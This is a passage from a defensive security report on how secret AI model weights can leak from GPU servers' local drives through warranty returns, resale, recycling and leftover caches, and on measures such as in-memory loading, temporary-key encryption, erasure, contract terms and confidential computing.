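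IBM explains in a 2023 brochure that defective storage parts typically become the manufacturer's property and "can be refurbished and sold". If a self-encrypting drive has no password, repairing it could make the weights readable again, unless the refurbisher also erases the drive.

IBM requires customers to wipe a drive before exchanging it under warranty, and refuses drives that still contain data. It acknowledges that a drive that isn't working probably can't be wiped, in which case the customer has to pay the retail price for a replacement despite the warranty. IBM was advertising a service that avoids this charge, and it described the exposure of confidential data as unlikely.

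That service lets customers keep failed drives, and other suppliers sell similar ones:

- NVIDIA offers two versions, according to NVIDIA's *Value Add Support Services*. One covers solid-state drives in DGX systems. The other, called "comprehensive", covers DGX systems and network switches.
- HPE, a server manufacturer, sells drive retention for three, four or five years. Its wider version also lets customers keep memory, network cards, processors and system boards.

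Media retention services, which let customers keep failed drives, are paid extras. NVIDIA lists media retention as optional for all its DGX products, so a customer who doesn't buy it should expect to send failed drives back. NVIDIA's *M.2 NVMe Boot Drive Replacement* says only that customers with the service "might be able to keep the failed drives for destruction" and tells them to check their policy.

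When the weights are secret, keeping a failed drive is worth the money. A replacement SSD costs very little compared with the GPUs in the same server, and even less compared with training a large model. But a cloud tenant can't make this choice, because the provider holds the support contract. The tenant can only ask whether that contract lets the provider keep failed drives.

### Leases, resale and recycling

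A drive that still works can be Purged before it leaves. It then matters who erases the drive and whether anyone can later prove it was erased.

| Route | Who receives the drive | Evidence the operator should have |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty exchange | The supplier, then possibly a buyer of refurbished parts | A sanitization record, if the drive could still be erased |
| Failed drive kept by the operator | A destruction contractor | A certificate of destruction listing the serial number |
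| End of lease | The leasing company, then its next customer or a buyer | A sanitization record for each drive, made before collection |
| Resale | A broker, then buyers the operator may never know | The same |
| Recycling | A recycler, and possibly a dealer in used chips | A certificate showing that the chips were destroyed |
| Return of a whole server | The supplier or leasing company | A record for every drive in the server |

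Operators sometimes return a complete server for repair, an option NVIDIA describes in the manual for its older DGX-2. If the main board has failed, the server can't run an erase program, but its drives may still work. A technician can move them to another machine and sanitize them there, or remove them before shipping if the support contract allows it.

Erasing drives before collection is safer than relying on a broker or leasing company to do it, because the operator can check the result and repeat the erase if necessary. If the recipient erases them, the operator gets an assurance only after the drives have gone.

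### Storing and destroying failed drives

Lambda removes drives that fail or reach the end of their life and secures them inside the data center until a certified contractor destroys them, so they are not returned under warranty. Lambda can give customers proof of destruction on request. However, the encryption Lambda describes covers its network storage, not the GPU nodes' local drives, so weights on a failed local drive could be readable before it is destroyed.

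Google also used to destroy every drive that failed its erasure check, as Pescitelli noted. It kept these drives in secure storage until they were destroyed, according to Google Cloud's 2018 white paper. Google tracked each device by barcode and asset tag from acquisition to destruction, and used metal detectors, among other measures, to stop people from carrying equipment out. Tracking is important because a drive waiting for destruction is small enough to pocket, and its loss wouldn't disrupt any server.

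Destroying an SSD requires breaking up its flash chips, which are small enough to pass whole through a shredder built for hard drives. A disintegrator avoids this by cutting the material repeatedly until it fits through a screen. NSA (2021) sets requirements for these machines and tests them on a random assortment of solid-state devices. SEM, a company that makes disintegrators, says in *Hard Drives vs. SSDs* that an approved machine must leave no piece with an edge longer than 2 mm.

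If a flash chip stores 10 gigabits per square millimeter, a 2 mm square can hold 5 GB. But cutting the chip also severs the wiring used to read it, and a thief would have to find and combine many pieces to rebuild a 167 GB share of the weights.

Destroying drives on site means no readable drive has to be shipped elsewhere. An employee can also check each serial number as the drive goes into the machine, which is better evidence of destruction than a certificate that arrives weeks later from another site.

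### What researchers have found on used drives

Researchers have repeatedly bought used drives and searched them for old data. In a study commissioned by the website Comparitech, the University of Hertfordshire examined 200 hard drives from online marketplaces, secondhand shops and auctions in the United States and Britain. StorageNewsletter reports that 59% still contained data from previous owners.

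A drive that looks empty may still hold data. TechRadar's *Here's why you should never sell used USB drives or SSDs* reports that researchers at Abertay University bought 100 used storage devices, 98 of which appeared to be empty. Using publicly available tools, they recovered every file from 42 devices and some files from another 26. Only 32 had been wiped properly. Most of the sellers had apparently tried to remove their data and probably thought they had succeeded.

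Companies that sell erasure or recovery services have published similar results. Recycling Today describes a 2019 study in which the recovery company Ontrack found data on 66 of 159 used drives. That is 42%, so this is probably the Blancco study that Buddhanoy cites for used SSDs. Recycling Today's headline refers to hard drives, so the figure may not be specific to SSDs.

Secure Data Recovery, another such company, bought 100 used hard drives and recovered data from 35. It didn't try to recover data from another 30, which were damaged. According to TechRadar's *Millions of deleted files recovered in hard drives purchased online*, the company said that many of the damaged and encrypted drives "would have been salvageable" with more effort. It might exaggerate this to sell repairs, but recovering data from broken drives is an established business.

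Most of these drives probably came from households and small companies, which are less careful than a data center should be. *The 2008 Australian study of remnant data* (2012) is closer to the case of a GPU server because it examined enterprise drives bought at auction. Many had not been erased, including some with information about critical infrastructure providers. But that study is old and covered hard disks. None of these studies gives a failure rate for NVMe drives from data centers.

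Data can also survive the recycling of the drive itself. For *In Search of Lost Data* (2021), Schneider, Lautner and colleagues examined 614 USB drives sold as new and recovered somebody's data from 75 of them (12%). They deliberately looked for the cheapest products, and one of the four research groups bought 500 drives from ten suppliers at $2 to $4 each.

The likely explanation is that recyclers remove memory chips from discarded phones, televisions and other devices and sell them to manufacturers, who may not know that the chips are used. Schneider and colleagues found no reliable sign of a reused chip, inside or outside the drive, other than the data itself.

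The problem seems limited to cheap drives. In a larger study, *Poor Sanitization Practices and Questionable Digital Evidence* (2025), Schneider, Fukami and colleagues recovered data from 76 of 1,211 low-cost drives (6%) and found no evidence of reused chips in 435 expensive ones. Many of the chips in the 2021 study also had a built-in controller, which makes them easier to reuse with their data intact than the separate flash chips in a server SSD. The studies don't show that chips from AI servers end up in cheap USB drives, but they do show that sending a device for recycling doesn't guarantee that anyone destroys its memory.

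### The Morgan Stanley case

*In the Matter of Morgan Stanley Smith Barney LLC* (2022), from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes in detail how Morgan Stanley lost control of retired equipment. The case concerns the bank's brokerage business, which closed two data centers in 2016. Morgan Stanley settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

It had hired a moving company with no experience in destroying data to remove about 4,900 devices. These included 53 storage arrays with about 1,000 hard drives. The plan was for a specialist company to wipe the drives and log its work in a database that Morgan Stanley could check. Then the arrangement fell apart:

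1. The moving company stopped using the specialist and began selling unwiped drives to another company, which believed they had already been wiped.
2. The buyer issued "certificates of indemnification", which stated only that it had taken the devices and accepted the risk of loss. The moving company forwarded them to Morgan Stanley as certificates of destruction.
3. Morgan Stanley didn't read the certificates, and continued to pay for wiping that nobody was doing.
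4. In October 2017, an IT consultant in Oklahoma who had bought some of the drives in an online auction emailed Morgan Stanley to say that he could read its data.

Morgan Stanley recovered another 14 drives in 2021, and 13 of them together held at least 140,000 pieces of customers' personal information. Most of the drives were still missing when the SEC issued its order. The company notified about 15 million customers and paid a $35 million penalty.

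The arrays striped data across their drives, so reading it required most of an array's drives in the correct order. Morgan Stanley therefore advised in its rules against transporting several drives from one array together unless the transport was secure. But the movers left the drives in their shelves, and the buyer resold the shelves with the drives inside. Returning the example node with all six drives in place would remove the protection of striping in the same way.

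A second failure involved devices in Morgan Stanley's branch offices that cached fragments of recently opened documents, so that employees didn't have to wait for the data center. The devices could encrypt their contents, but Morgan Stanley didn't turn this on until 2018. Because of a software flaw, the devices then encrypted only new or overwritten data and left older fragments readable. When Morgan Stanley later checked its records, it couldn't find 42 of these devices.

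Even a genuine certificate can be hard to match to a drive. In 2017, the same moving company certified the destruction of 61 servers without listing their 244 drives. When Morgan Stanley asked for a list, the serial numbers didn't match its own records, because each drive carried more than one number and the two companies had recorded different ones. The drives were already gone, so Morgan Stanley had to get information from the manufacturers to confirm that the listed drives were its own. An operator can avoid this by recording every number on the label, and the one the drive reports electronically, before the drive leaves the server.

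## How much would a partial copy of a model be worth?

A single drive from a striped set is probably worth little as a working model, because it contains a strip of every layer but no complete layer. It can still reveal how the model is built, and several drives together can come close to a full copy. The next tenant on a badly cleaned node isn't limited to a partial copy, because that tenant gets all six drives.

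### How weight files are laid out

A model's weights are grouped into tensors, which are tables of numbers. In safetensors, a widely used file format documented on docs.rs, a file has three parts:

- eight bytes that give the size of the header;
- the header, a piece of readable text that lists each tensor's name, number format, shape and position;
- the numbers themselves, as raw bytes without labels.

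Developers usually divide a large model into many such files, called shards, and add an index that records which shard contains which tensor.

Suppose the 1 TB example model has 200 shards of 5 GB each and is a mixture of experts, a common design for large models. Each layer contains several hundred small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each piece of text to a few of them. The experts take up 980 GB, in about 67,000 tensors of 7,168 by 2,048 one-byte weights. The other 20 GB includes the routers and the attention weights, which the model uses for every piece of text.

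### One drive of six

Each expert tensor is 14.7 MB. If the node stripes data in 512 KiB pieces, it splits each tensor into 28 pieces and puts four or five on each drive. One drive therefore has about a sixth of every expert but no complete expert.

The headers survive striping much better. At about 150 bytes per tensor, a shard's header is about 50 KB, so it usually fits inside one piece. A single drive would have the complete headers of about 33 of the 200 shards.

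A working or repaired drive returns the fragments in order, but someone who reads the bare flash chips gets 167 GB as about 10 million pages and has to work out their order. Pages of text or pictures often contain clues about which page comes next, but weights look almost like random noise and contain few.

### One node of four

Operators often spread a model over more GPUs than its size requires to serve more users. *ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang et al., 2026), a Huawei paper about recovering from hardware failures, reports that DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters, needed at least 320 GPUs for the stage that generates text.

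Suppose that four nodes share the example model. The amount on each node's drives depends on how the operator divides it.

| How the nodes divide the model | What one node caches | Size | Share on one of its six drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every node caches everything | The whole model | 1 TB | 167 GB |
| By expert | A quarter of the experts, and all the other weights | 265 GB | 44 GB |
| By layer | A quarter of the layers, complete | 250 GB | 42 GB |
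| Within each tensor | A quarter of every tensor | 250 GB | 42 GB |

A node's drives can hold a full copy of a model even when the model is split across GPUs. AWS's HyperPod, for example, caches a full copy on every node, so someone with one node's drives would have enough to steal the model.

When nodes divide a model by expert, a machine failure can destroy the only copy of some experts, so operators often keep duplicates. *Surviving Partial Rank Failures in Wide Expert-Parallel MoE Inference* (2026) describes a system that keeps backup experts in main memory, which is erased when the power goes off. If an operator caches the duplicates on local drives instead, a node could hold more than its quarter of the model.

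### Would a model with missing parts work?

Researchers sometimes prune models, deliberately removing parts to make them smaller, and some models still perform surprisingly well. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, removed half of the experts from Kimi K2, an open model with a trillion parameters, and its accuracy at writing code fell by no more than 2%. But they had the complete model and used it to measure which experts contributed least, whereas a thief would have only the parts that happened to be on the drive.

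Li and colleagues' experiment is closer to an accidental loss. They disabled some of DeepSeek V3's experts without retraining the model, then ran ten tests. In one version they disabled experts at regular intervals, and in the other, the experts each test used most.

| Experts missing | Average score, regular intervals | Average score, most-used experts | School math, regular intervals | School math, most-used experts |
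|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3% | 68.3% | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 1 in 32 | 67.9% | 68.1% | 63.5% | 65.0% |
| 1 in 4 | 64.1% | 62.5% | 53.4% | 31.8% |
| 1 in 2 | 63.1% | 54.2% | 52.3% | 11.1% |

The average scores overstate the damaged model's ability, because most of the tests are multiple choice and guessing earns points. The math scores are a better guide to whether the model can still do useful work.

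If the four nodes divided the example model by expert, a thief with the drives from three of them would be missing a quarter of the experts. With that many missing, DeepSeek V3 still worked but lost between a sixth and half of its math score. Li and colleagues found minimal loss of accuracy when up to 1 in 32 experts were missing. A thief with the drives from only one node would be missing three-quarters of the experts, more than Li and colleagues tested.

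The routers and attention weights stayed intact in this experiment. The methods compared in *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) also leave attention untouched. A thief with one drive from a striped set of six would be missing five-sixths of the router and attention weights too.

Missing layers tend to do more damage. In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) found one layer in the open model OLMo whose removal alone cut accuracy by 66% on average. They also removed random layers from Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, and retrained what was left. They scored the results on a scale from 0 (guessing) to 100 (perfect). With a quarter of its layers missing, the model did about as well as versions where they had carefully chosen which layers to remove, which scored about 60. With half missing it scored 20.5, and with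 three-quarters missing 9.4. If a model were divided by layer across four nodes, a thief who had one node would be missing three-quarters of the layers.

Removing layers does more damage to other models. In *Scalpel and Brush* (2026), an AI agent tried to remove layers from a small model and repair the damage. It removed just one of the 28 layers, and only after the researchers doubled the loss of quality they would accept.

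Retraining also requires good data. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) retrained pruned models on answers from the intact originals, which a thief wouldn't have. Even after retraining on the same kind of school math problems as the test, a Llama model scored only 51.5%, compared with 79.3% before pruning. On a broader set of writing, math and coding tasks, retraining on a public dataset gave results about 31 percentage points worse than retraining on the original model's answers.

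If the developer sells access to the model, a thief could buy answers from it. But the thief could also use those answers to train a different model to imitate the original, without any stolen weights.

A stolen drive would hold different data from the models in these experiments. Pruning removes whole experts or layers and leaves the others unchanged, whereas a striped drive holds part of every tensor. Nobody appears to have tested whether retraining could rebuild a useful model from a sixth of every tensor, or from five-sixths. A 2024 report on securing model weights by RAND, a US research organization, similarly leaves open whether attackers who infer weights from a model's answers would find only a portion of them useful.

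A thief can also download a complete open model, such as Kimi K2, for free. A damaged model is worth repairing only if the result would be better than the open model.

### Collecting several drives

Fragments from different nodes can be combined into a complete copy. In the earlier example, a fleet of 1,000 nodes loses 60 drives a year. If all the nodes cache the same model and stripe it identically, each failed drive holds one of six slices. Someone collecting these drives at random would need about 15 on average to get all six slices. A supplier that received all 60 would almost certainly have the complete model, if the drives were readable and nobody had encrypted or erased the weights.

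Striping therefore protects a large fleet much less than it protects a single node. An operator would miss this by judging each failed drive separately, as "only a sixth of the model".

### What can a fragment reveal?

Most layers in a large model have the same structure, so the 33 headers on one drive would probably reveal the number of experts, the size of the tensors and the number formats. RAND notes that a thief might infer a model's architecture from the structure of its weights even without other documents.

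Competitors might find the architecture useful, but they have easier ways to learn it. Many employees need to know it, and an engineer can remember it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) says that some technical insights can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The weights also reveal little directly about the training data or methods, which may be more valuable than the architecture.

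A fragment of a private fine-tune could be worth more. Many companies take an open model and train it further on their own data. A thief who stole a sixth of the resulting weights could fill in the rest from the open original and have a complete model with about a sixth of the company's changes. That model would probably run, since fine-tuning often changes weights only slightly, but how much of the company's work it would retain is untested.

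Companies can also save a fine-tune as an adapter, a small file of additional weights that works with the original model. An adapter might take up 1 GB or less, so a single drive could easily contain all of it if the volume isn't striped.

### How does this compare with other ways to steal weights?

RAND's 2024 report, which draws on interviews with 32 experts, lists 38 ways to steal weights, two of which cover leftover caches. An attacker could find an extra, less secure copy, including a temporary one that somebody forgot to delete, or could get direct physical access, which includes taking discarded drives. RAND calls drives that nobody has wiped or destroyed "an easy and low-risk opportunity."

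Many of the other routes can lead to a complete copy. An attacker might steal an employee's password, bribe an insider or exploit a software flaw. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that it could copy all the other fine-tuned models in a project on Google's Vertex AI platform by deploying a malicious model there.

Stealing a complete copy saves the thief the cost of training, which RAND gives as a reported $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Stealing a sixth of the weights doesn't save a sixth of that cost if the thief can't make them work.

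RAND also defines five security levels, from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which should stop top-priority operations by the most capable states. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a group with over 50 participants is developing a standard for SL5 that covers physical, insider and supply-chain security as well as cyberattacks. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) predicts that data centers for frontier AI will face both states and sophisticated insiders. Such attackers have many options, but buying a used drive has the advantage of setting off no alarms in the owner's network.

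The value of leftovers is very different for the three kinds of reader.

The next tenant could gain the most for the least effort. Renting an eight-GPU node for an hour costs $24 at $3 per GPU-hour, and if the provider hasn't cleaned the drives, the whole model may be there in its original order. The data-erasure company Blancco reports that a 2025 IEEE standard rates unsanitized drives as "almost certain" to yield meaningful data, whatever the attacker's skill. But renting is a poor way to target a particular model, because tenants can't choose whose node they get and even a basic wipe leaves them with nothing.

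An administrator or intruder needs the data left on the drives only if they gain access after the tenant has gone, because before then they can copy the intact model from the running node.

A laboratory is the most likely to end up with only part of a model. One striped drive would give it the architecture and perhaps some of a private fine-tune. To get a working frontier model, it would need several drives, an unstriped drive or a whole returned server. That effort makes sense for a state or a well-funded competitor that has no easier way to get the model.

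### Has anyone recovered weights from a reused drive?

There appears to be no public case of anyone recovering a company's secret model weights from a reused, returned or discarded drive. *Encryption at Rest for AI Models and Data*, an article by the GPU server rental company GigaGPU, describes weights reaching a recycler on an unwiped drive, but only as a hypothetical.

The best-known leaks happened in other ways. RAND counts one known irreversible leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time, Meta's Llama in 2023, and arguably a second, a Mistral model in 2024. Both copies apparently came from people or companies the developers had allowed to use the models.

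A theft from a used drive would be hard to detect. Reading the drive leaves no trace in the owner's logs, and a thief who runs the model privately has no reason to reveal the theft. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

Someone who found weights by accident might not recognize them, either. The consultant who bought Morgan Stanley's old drives could tell whose data he had, but a weight file doesn't have to include its owner's name. The studies of second-hand drives mostly covered household and office devices, which are unlikely to hold a frontier model.

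The lack of reports is better evidence that nobody has found a famous model on an old drive and posted it online. Other people would have downloaded it and tried to identify it. When Llama leaked, the news came out within days.

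## What can the owner of the weights do?

The owner's best protection is to keep readable weights off the local drives, either by loading the model straight into memory or by encrypting the cache with a temporary key. Both methods work without the provider's help, including when a job ends but the company keeps the node, a case that no provider's cleaning covers. It also helps to erase the drives before releasing the node and to write terms into the contract.

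### When the job ends but the instance doesn't

Providers erase drives when a customer gives up a machine. A company that rents GPUs for a year may run dozens of jobs on the same nodes, and the provider has no reason to erase anything between jobs. The next job on a node could belong to another team, a contractor or, if the company resells computing, one of its customers.

Many GPU clusters run on Kubernetes, which runs each program in a "pod", a group of one or more containers that can share storage. According to Kubernetes' *Volumes*, whether a weight file remains after its pod is removed depends on where the pod stored it.

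| Storage type | What it is | After a container crash | After Kubernetes removes the pod |
|---|---|---|---|
| emptyDir | A scratch folder that belongs to the pod, on disk or in memory | Kept | Deleted |
| hostPath | A folder on the node itself | Kept | Kept |
| Local persistent volume | A drive, partition or folder that pods can claim | Kept | Kept |

A cache has to outlive the pod to be useful, so caching software uses hostPath or local persistent volumes. AWS's HyperPod uses a hostPath folder, although the Kubernetes documentation advises against hostPath where possible because of its many security risks. HyperPod gives each deployment its own cache folder, which pods can only read. That prevents accidents, but a pod with permission to mount the parent folder could still copy another team's weights.

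Weights can also stay on the local drives after the program that copied them there is gone. AWS's instructions for preloading a model by hand have the customer run a temporary pod that copies the weights from S3 to the drives, then delete the pod. The instructions include no step for removing the weights later. HyperPod's automatic caching, by contrast, deletes the files when the customer deletes the deployment.

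When a customer points HyperPod to a new model, the software builds a new cache, switches to it, and then deletes the old one, so both models are on the drives for a while. But if the customer uploads new weights to the same S3 location, HyperPod doesn't detect the change and keeps using the cached version, according to AWS. A company that withdrew a model by overwriting it in S3 would still have the old weights on every node.

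Operators "drain" a node before maintenance, which moves its ordinary pods elsewhere. Draining deletes those pods' emptyDir folders but leaves hostPath folders and local persistent volumes in place while technicians work on the machine.

When a user gives up a persistent volume, a "reclaim policy" determines what Kubernetes does with it:

- Under Retain, the data stays and nobody else can claim the volume. An administrator is supposed to clean it by hand. If the administrator skips that step and registers the same drive again as a new volume, the next user may find the old files.
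- Recycle, which Kubernetes now discourages, runs an ordinary delete command and offers the volume to the next user.
- Delete removes the volume and the storage behind it, if the storage software supports this.

A separate program, *sig-storage-local-static-provisioner*, cleans local volumes. Without it, users have to clean them up themselves. Operators who run it should check whether it erases the drive or only deletes files, since deleted weights can remain in the flash memory.

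A node could also hold a model that it never ran. HyperPod copies a model to all its target nodes before starting any pods, and KServe, an open-source program for serving models on Kubernetes, runs a download job on every node in a chosen group. The uninstall instructions in KServe's *LocalModel Installation* list cleaning up the cached models as an "optional" step after removing the caching software. It's safer to delete the cached models first, while the software that manages them is still running.

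The owner can use both systems to track copies of the weights. HyperPod labels each node that has a complete cache, and KServe lists the models on each node. However, HyperPod removes the label if a cache becomes unhealthy, so a node without a label may still hold some of the weights.

### What each measure stops

The table adds a fourth reader, the next job on the same node, to the three from earlier sections.

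| Measure | Next job | Next tenant | Administrator or intruder during use | Laboratory | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load into memory only | Stopped | Stopped | Not stopped | Stopped | A download at each start |
| Encrypt the cache with a temporary key | Stopped once the key is gone | Stopped | Usually not stopped | Stopped | Processor time, and a new download after each reboot |
| Erase before release | Stopped if the owner also erases between jobs | Stopped | Not stopped | Stopped by a Purge | A few minutes per node |
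| Require the provider to sanitize drives and keep records | Not stopped | Stopped | Not stopped | Stopped by a Purge | Negotiation |
| Contract terms for failed drives | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped | Stopped for those drives | Replacement drives |
| Confidential computing | Stopped | Stopped | Mostly stopped | Stopped while the key is secret | Special hardware and engineering |

### Loading without a disk copy

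A server can stream weights from storage through its main memory into the GPUs without writing them to a local drive. At the speed of Microsoft's streaming test, about 6.7 GB per second, the 1 TB example model would load in about two and a half minutes, about as long as it takes to read from local NVMe drives. An owner with fast network storage therefore loses almost no loading time by not having a cache.

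Loading weights from slow storage takes much longer. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured a shared network file system that delivered 34.7 MB per second when the server had no recent copy of the data in memory. At that speed, the 16.4 GB test model takes about eight minutes to read, and the example model would take eight hours. The node's own storage, which wasn't a local NVMe drive, was 3.75 times as fast.

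New servers can also copy weights from a server that is already running the model. The ModelExpress software described in NVIDIA's *Model Caching* does this over RDMA, which moves data directly between the memories of two machines. *FlashBoot* (2026) presents a similar system for copying from one GPU to another. *fabric-lib* (2025) reports moving the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2 from 256 training GPUs to 128 inference GPUs in 1.2 seconds, though few operators have that much networking hardware. The first server still has to get the weights from somewhere else, and in that case ModelExpress falls back to storage, which can be a hostPath folder on a local drive.

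Kubernetes can also create an emptyDir folder in main memory, where programs can use the weights like ordinary files. The files count toward the container's memory limit, so the example model would need 1 TB of main memory for this copy alone.

Several settings can put a copy on disk without the owner noticing:

- vLLM, a popular program for serving models, streams weights only if the operator selects that option. In Microsoft's setup, its default loader first downloads the whole model to a local disk.
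- The same streaming option can also read from a folder on disk. NVIDIA points out that it doesn't change where the files come from, so seeing it in a server's settings doesn't prove that there is no disk copy.
- HyperPod has a "prefetch" option that places weights in main memory. But if the model isn't on the node yet, AWS's sample script for this option first copies it to the NVMe drive and then from there to memory.
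- SGLang, another serving program, streams the weights but saves configuration and tokenizer files locally. These are much less valuable than the weights, but they can reveal how the model is built.

The owner can easily check for cached weights by starting the model on a clean node and seeing how much drive space it uses, since an unexpected increase of 1 TB would be easy to notice.

### Encrypting the cache with a temporary key

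If the owner wants a local cache, Linux can encrypt it with a built-in feature called dm-crypt. This encrypts data on its way from the file system to the drive and decrypts it on the way back, so the serving program doesn't need any changes. For a weight cache, the steps are:

1. When the node starts, generate a random key and keep it only in memory.
2. Use dm-crypt to encrypt the local volume with that key, in a mode that doesn't store the key on the drive.
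3. Create a file system on the encrypted volume and download the weights to it.
4. When the job ends, close the volume, which removes the key from memory.

A node that runs several jobs can give each one its own encrypted volume and key. Closing one volume makes that job's weights unreadable without affecting the other caches, whereas erasing the whole drive would remove them all.

AWS's *How to Protect Data at Rest with Amazon EC2 Instance Store Encryption* gives a script that uses LUKS, a standard format that stores the encryption key on the drive, encrypted with a password. The administrator encrypts the password with AWS's key management service and saves it in S3, and each instance fetches and decrypts the password at startup. This suits data that must survive a reboot, but for a weight cache it creates extra copies of the key that the owner would have to destroy later.

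The script's encryption is also weaker than the AES-256 that AWS describes in the article. The sample output shows a 256-bit XTS key, which consists of two 128-bit AES keys. An owner who wants AES-256 has to request a 512-bit key.

### A shutdown, a crash and a stolen drive

Suppose that the example node encrypts its combined volume with one temporary key of 64 bytes.

In a normal shutdown, the operator stops the serving program and closes the volume. Each of the six drives still holds 167 GB of ciphertext, but the key no longer exists. The next tenant might be able to read the ciphertext, but can't recover any weights from it. However, a routine reboot also loses the cache, so the node has to download 1 TB again.

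If only the serving program crashes, the encrypted volume stays open and the program can restart from the cache. If the operating system crashes or the power fails, the key should disappear with the contents of main memory, although a quick restart might not clear it, as with CoreWeave's in-memory key. The main advantage over erasing is that no cleanup script has to run.

If a thief or technician pulls one drive from the running node, they get 167 GB of ciphertext, but the key stays in the server. Taking all six drives gives them the whole model, but it is still encrypted. If they take the whole server without cutting its power, or copy its memory first, they may also get the key and be able to decrypt the weights.

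### How much does encryption slow loading?

Decryption uses the server's main processors. If one processor core can decrypt 2 GB per second, reading the cache at 7 GB per second keeps about three and a half cores busy. Reading all six drives at their full combined speed of 42 GB per second would take 21 cores. The serving program makes little other use of those cores while the weights load.

Even if encryption cut the reading speed in half, loading the example model would take about five minutes instead of two and a half. The delay would occur only when the model starts, because after that it runs from GPU memory.

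The effect on the whole startup may be smaller. Kabakibo and colleagues found that total startup time differed by only about 4% between loading models from SSDs and loading them from a copy in main memory. Loading accounted for 7–10% of startup time in those tests. Their models were smaller than the example's, though, and loading takes a larger share of startup time as models grow.

The slowdown from encryption depends on the processor, the Linux version and the encryption settings, so owners should measure it on their own nodes. They need to empty the operating system's file cache before each run, as Kabakibo and colleagues did. Otherwise Linux may read the weights from memory instead of the drive, and the test will show no slowdown.

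### Copies outside the encrypted cache

Encrypting one volume doesn't protect copies of the weights elsewhere. When memory runs short, Linux can move data from main memory to a "swap" area on a drive, including weights in a memory-based emptyDir folder. The owner can turn swap off or encrypt it with another random key.

Crash dumps are more dangerous because they can contain the dm-crypt key. When the operating system crashes, Linux can save parts of its memory for engineers to study. If a dump containing the key goes to an unencrypted boot drive, those 64 bytes are enough to unlock the 1 TB on the six data drives. A dump of the serving program can also contain weights. Owners should disable both kinds of dump on nodes with secret weights, or send them to encrypted storage. They should also disable hibernation, which writes the contents of memory, including the key, to disk.

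Temporary files are easy to overlook. AWS notes that its script encrypts only the new file system and leaves other locations, such as the user's home folder, unencrypted. Tools for downloading or converting models often save files in the home folder or a general temporary folder. Encrypting all the local drives is safest. If that isn't possible, every tool has to use the encrypted volume for its temporary files.

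Owners can also search for stray copies. NVIDIA points out that Hugging Face's download software names large files after their SHA-256 hash, a fingerprint of their contents. An operator can search every drive for those names. Files with other names take longer to check because the operator has to compute each large file's hash.

### Erasing before release

Before giving up a node, the owner should:

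1. Delete the model through the caching software, not by hand. KServe's software starts a new download if it can't find the model's files, so deleting them manually could bring the weights back.
2. Close any encrypted volumes.
3. Erase the drives, with a Sanitize command if the machine allows it, or otherwise by overwriting the volume.
4. Record the drives' serial numbers and the result of each erase.
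5. Delete the instance instead of only stopping it, since Google and Microsoft promise to destroy their keys only on deletion.

Step 3 should include the boot drive if it might hold swap, dumps or temporary files. A tenant has to start the server from another system before erasing the boot drive, so it may be easier to let the provider erase it.

An erase script can't help if the node disappears before the script runs, for example when the provider reclaims a spot instance. Erasing is therefore a good addition to encrypting the cache, but it shouldn't replace encryption.

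The owner can erase a retained node's drives between jobs whenever the next job isn't allowed to access the weights. This also erases the other caches on those drives, so it works best when one team has the whole node.

### What to put in the contract

A tenant can't watch the provider erase a drive or track a failed drive after it leaves the building, so the contract has to cover both. The terms below would close the main gaps.

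| Term | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| The provider Purges every local drive in full before anyone else uses it, by a named technique | "Sanitize" could mean TRIM or a quick format |
| A drive that fails the erase stays out of service | Software may fall back to a weaker method |
| The customer receives a record for each serial number, with the technique, date and result | A general certificate doesn't cover particular drives |
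| The provider reports every drive it replaces during the rental | The final records would miss drives that left earlier |
| Failed drives stay in the building until the provider destroys them | Warranty returns can put readable weights in a supplier's hands |
| The same terms apply to subcontractors | Drives may pass through several companies |

The customer can check the records by noting the serial numbers of all six drives at the start of the rental and again at the end. Every drive on either list should have a record showing that the provider sanitized or destroyed it. A drive that the provider installed and then removed during the rental would be on neither list, so the customer also needs the replacement reports.

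If each replacement drive costs $2,000, keeping all 60 drives that fail in a year in the earlier fleet of 1,000 nodes adds $120,000, or $120 per node. That is less than 0.1% of the cost of renting one eight-GPU node for a year, which is about $210,000 at $3 per GPU-hour.

Large customers can probably get most of these terms, and NVIDIA already requires its own suppliers to erase drives between tenants. A company renting one node by the hour will usually have to accept the provider's standard contract. If the provider breaks even a good contract, the owner can only claim damages, which won't make stolen weights secret again. For failed drives in particular, encrypting the cache from the start is more reliable than any promise about what happens to the drives later.

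### What does confidential computing add?

The temporary key and the decrypted weights are in the server's memory, where an administrator or intruder who controls the host may be able to read them. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by running the program in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of memory that the hardware protects even from the operating system and the hypervisor.

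Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a design for running AI models in this way. (Pattern Labs is an AI security company.) It protects the weights as follows:

1. The owner encrypts the weights and puts them in ordinary cloud storage. A key management service holds the key.
2. The server copies the encrypted weights into the TEE.
3. The TEE sends the key service a signed "attestation" that identifies the program it is running. This includes a temporary public key.
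4. The key service checks the attestation, encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key, and sends it back.
5. The TEE decrypts the weights and runs the model.

The GPUs need protection too. Some, such as NVIDIA's H100, can create a TEE of their own. With other GPUs, the weights have to travel from the processor to the GPU unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this approach isn't completely secure.

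This design makes local caching safer because the server can cache the encrypted files as it received them. An administrator who copies the cache gets only ciphertext, provided the program in the TEE never writes decrypted weights to the drive. For this reason, Pattern Labs and Anthropic want everyone involved to be able to inspect the program's source code.

But the key lasts much longer than a temporary one, because it also decrypts the permanent copy in cloud storage and the owner can't destroy it whenever a node changes hands. If a drive with the encrypted cache left the data center in March and an attacker broke into the key service in December, the attacker could decrypt the old cache. Pattern Labs and Anthropic use the term "harvest now, decrypt later" for any attack in which a thief keeps encrypted weights until a way to decrypt them appears.

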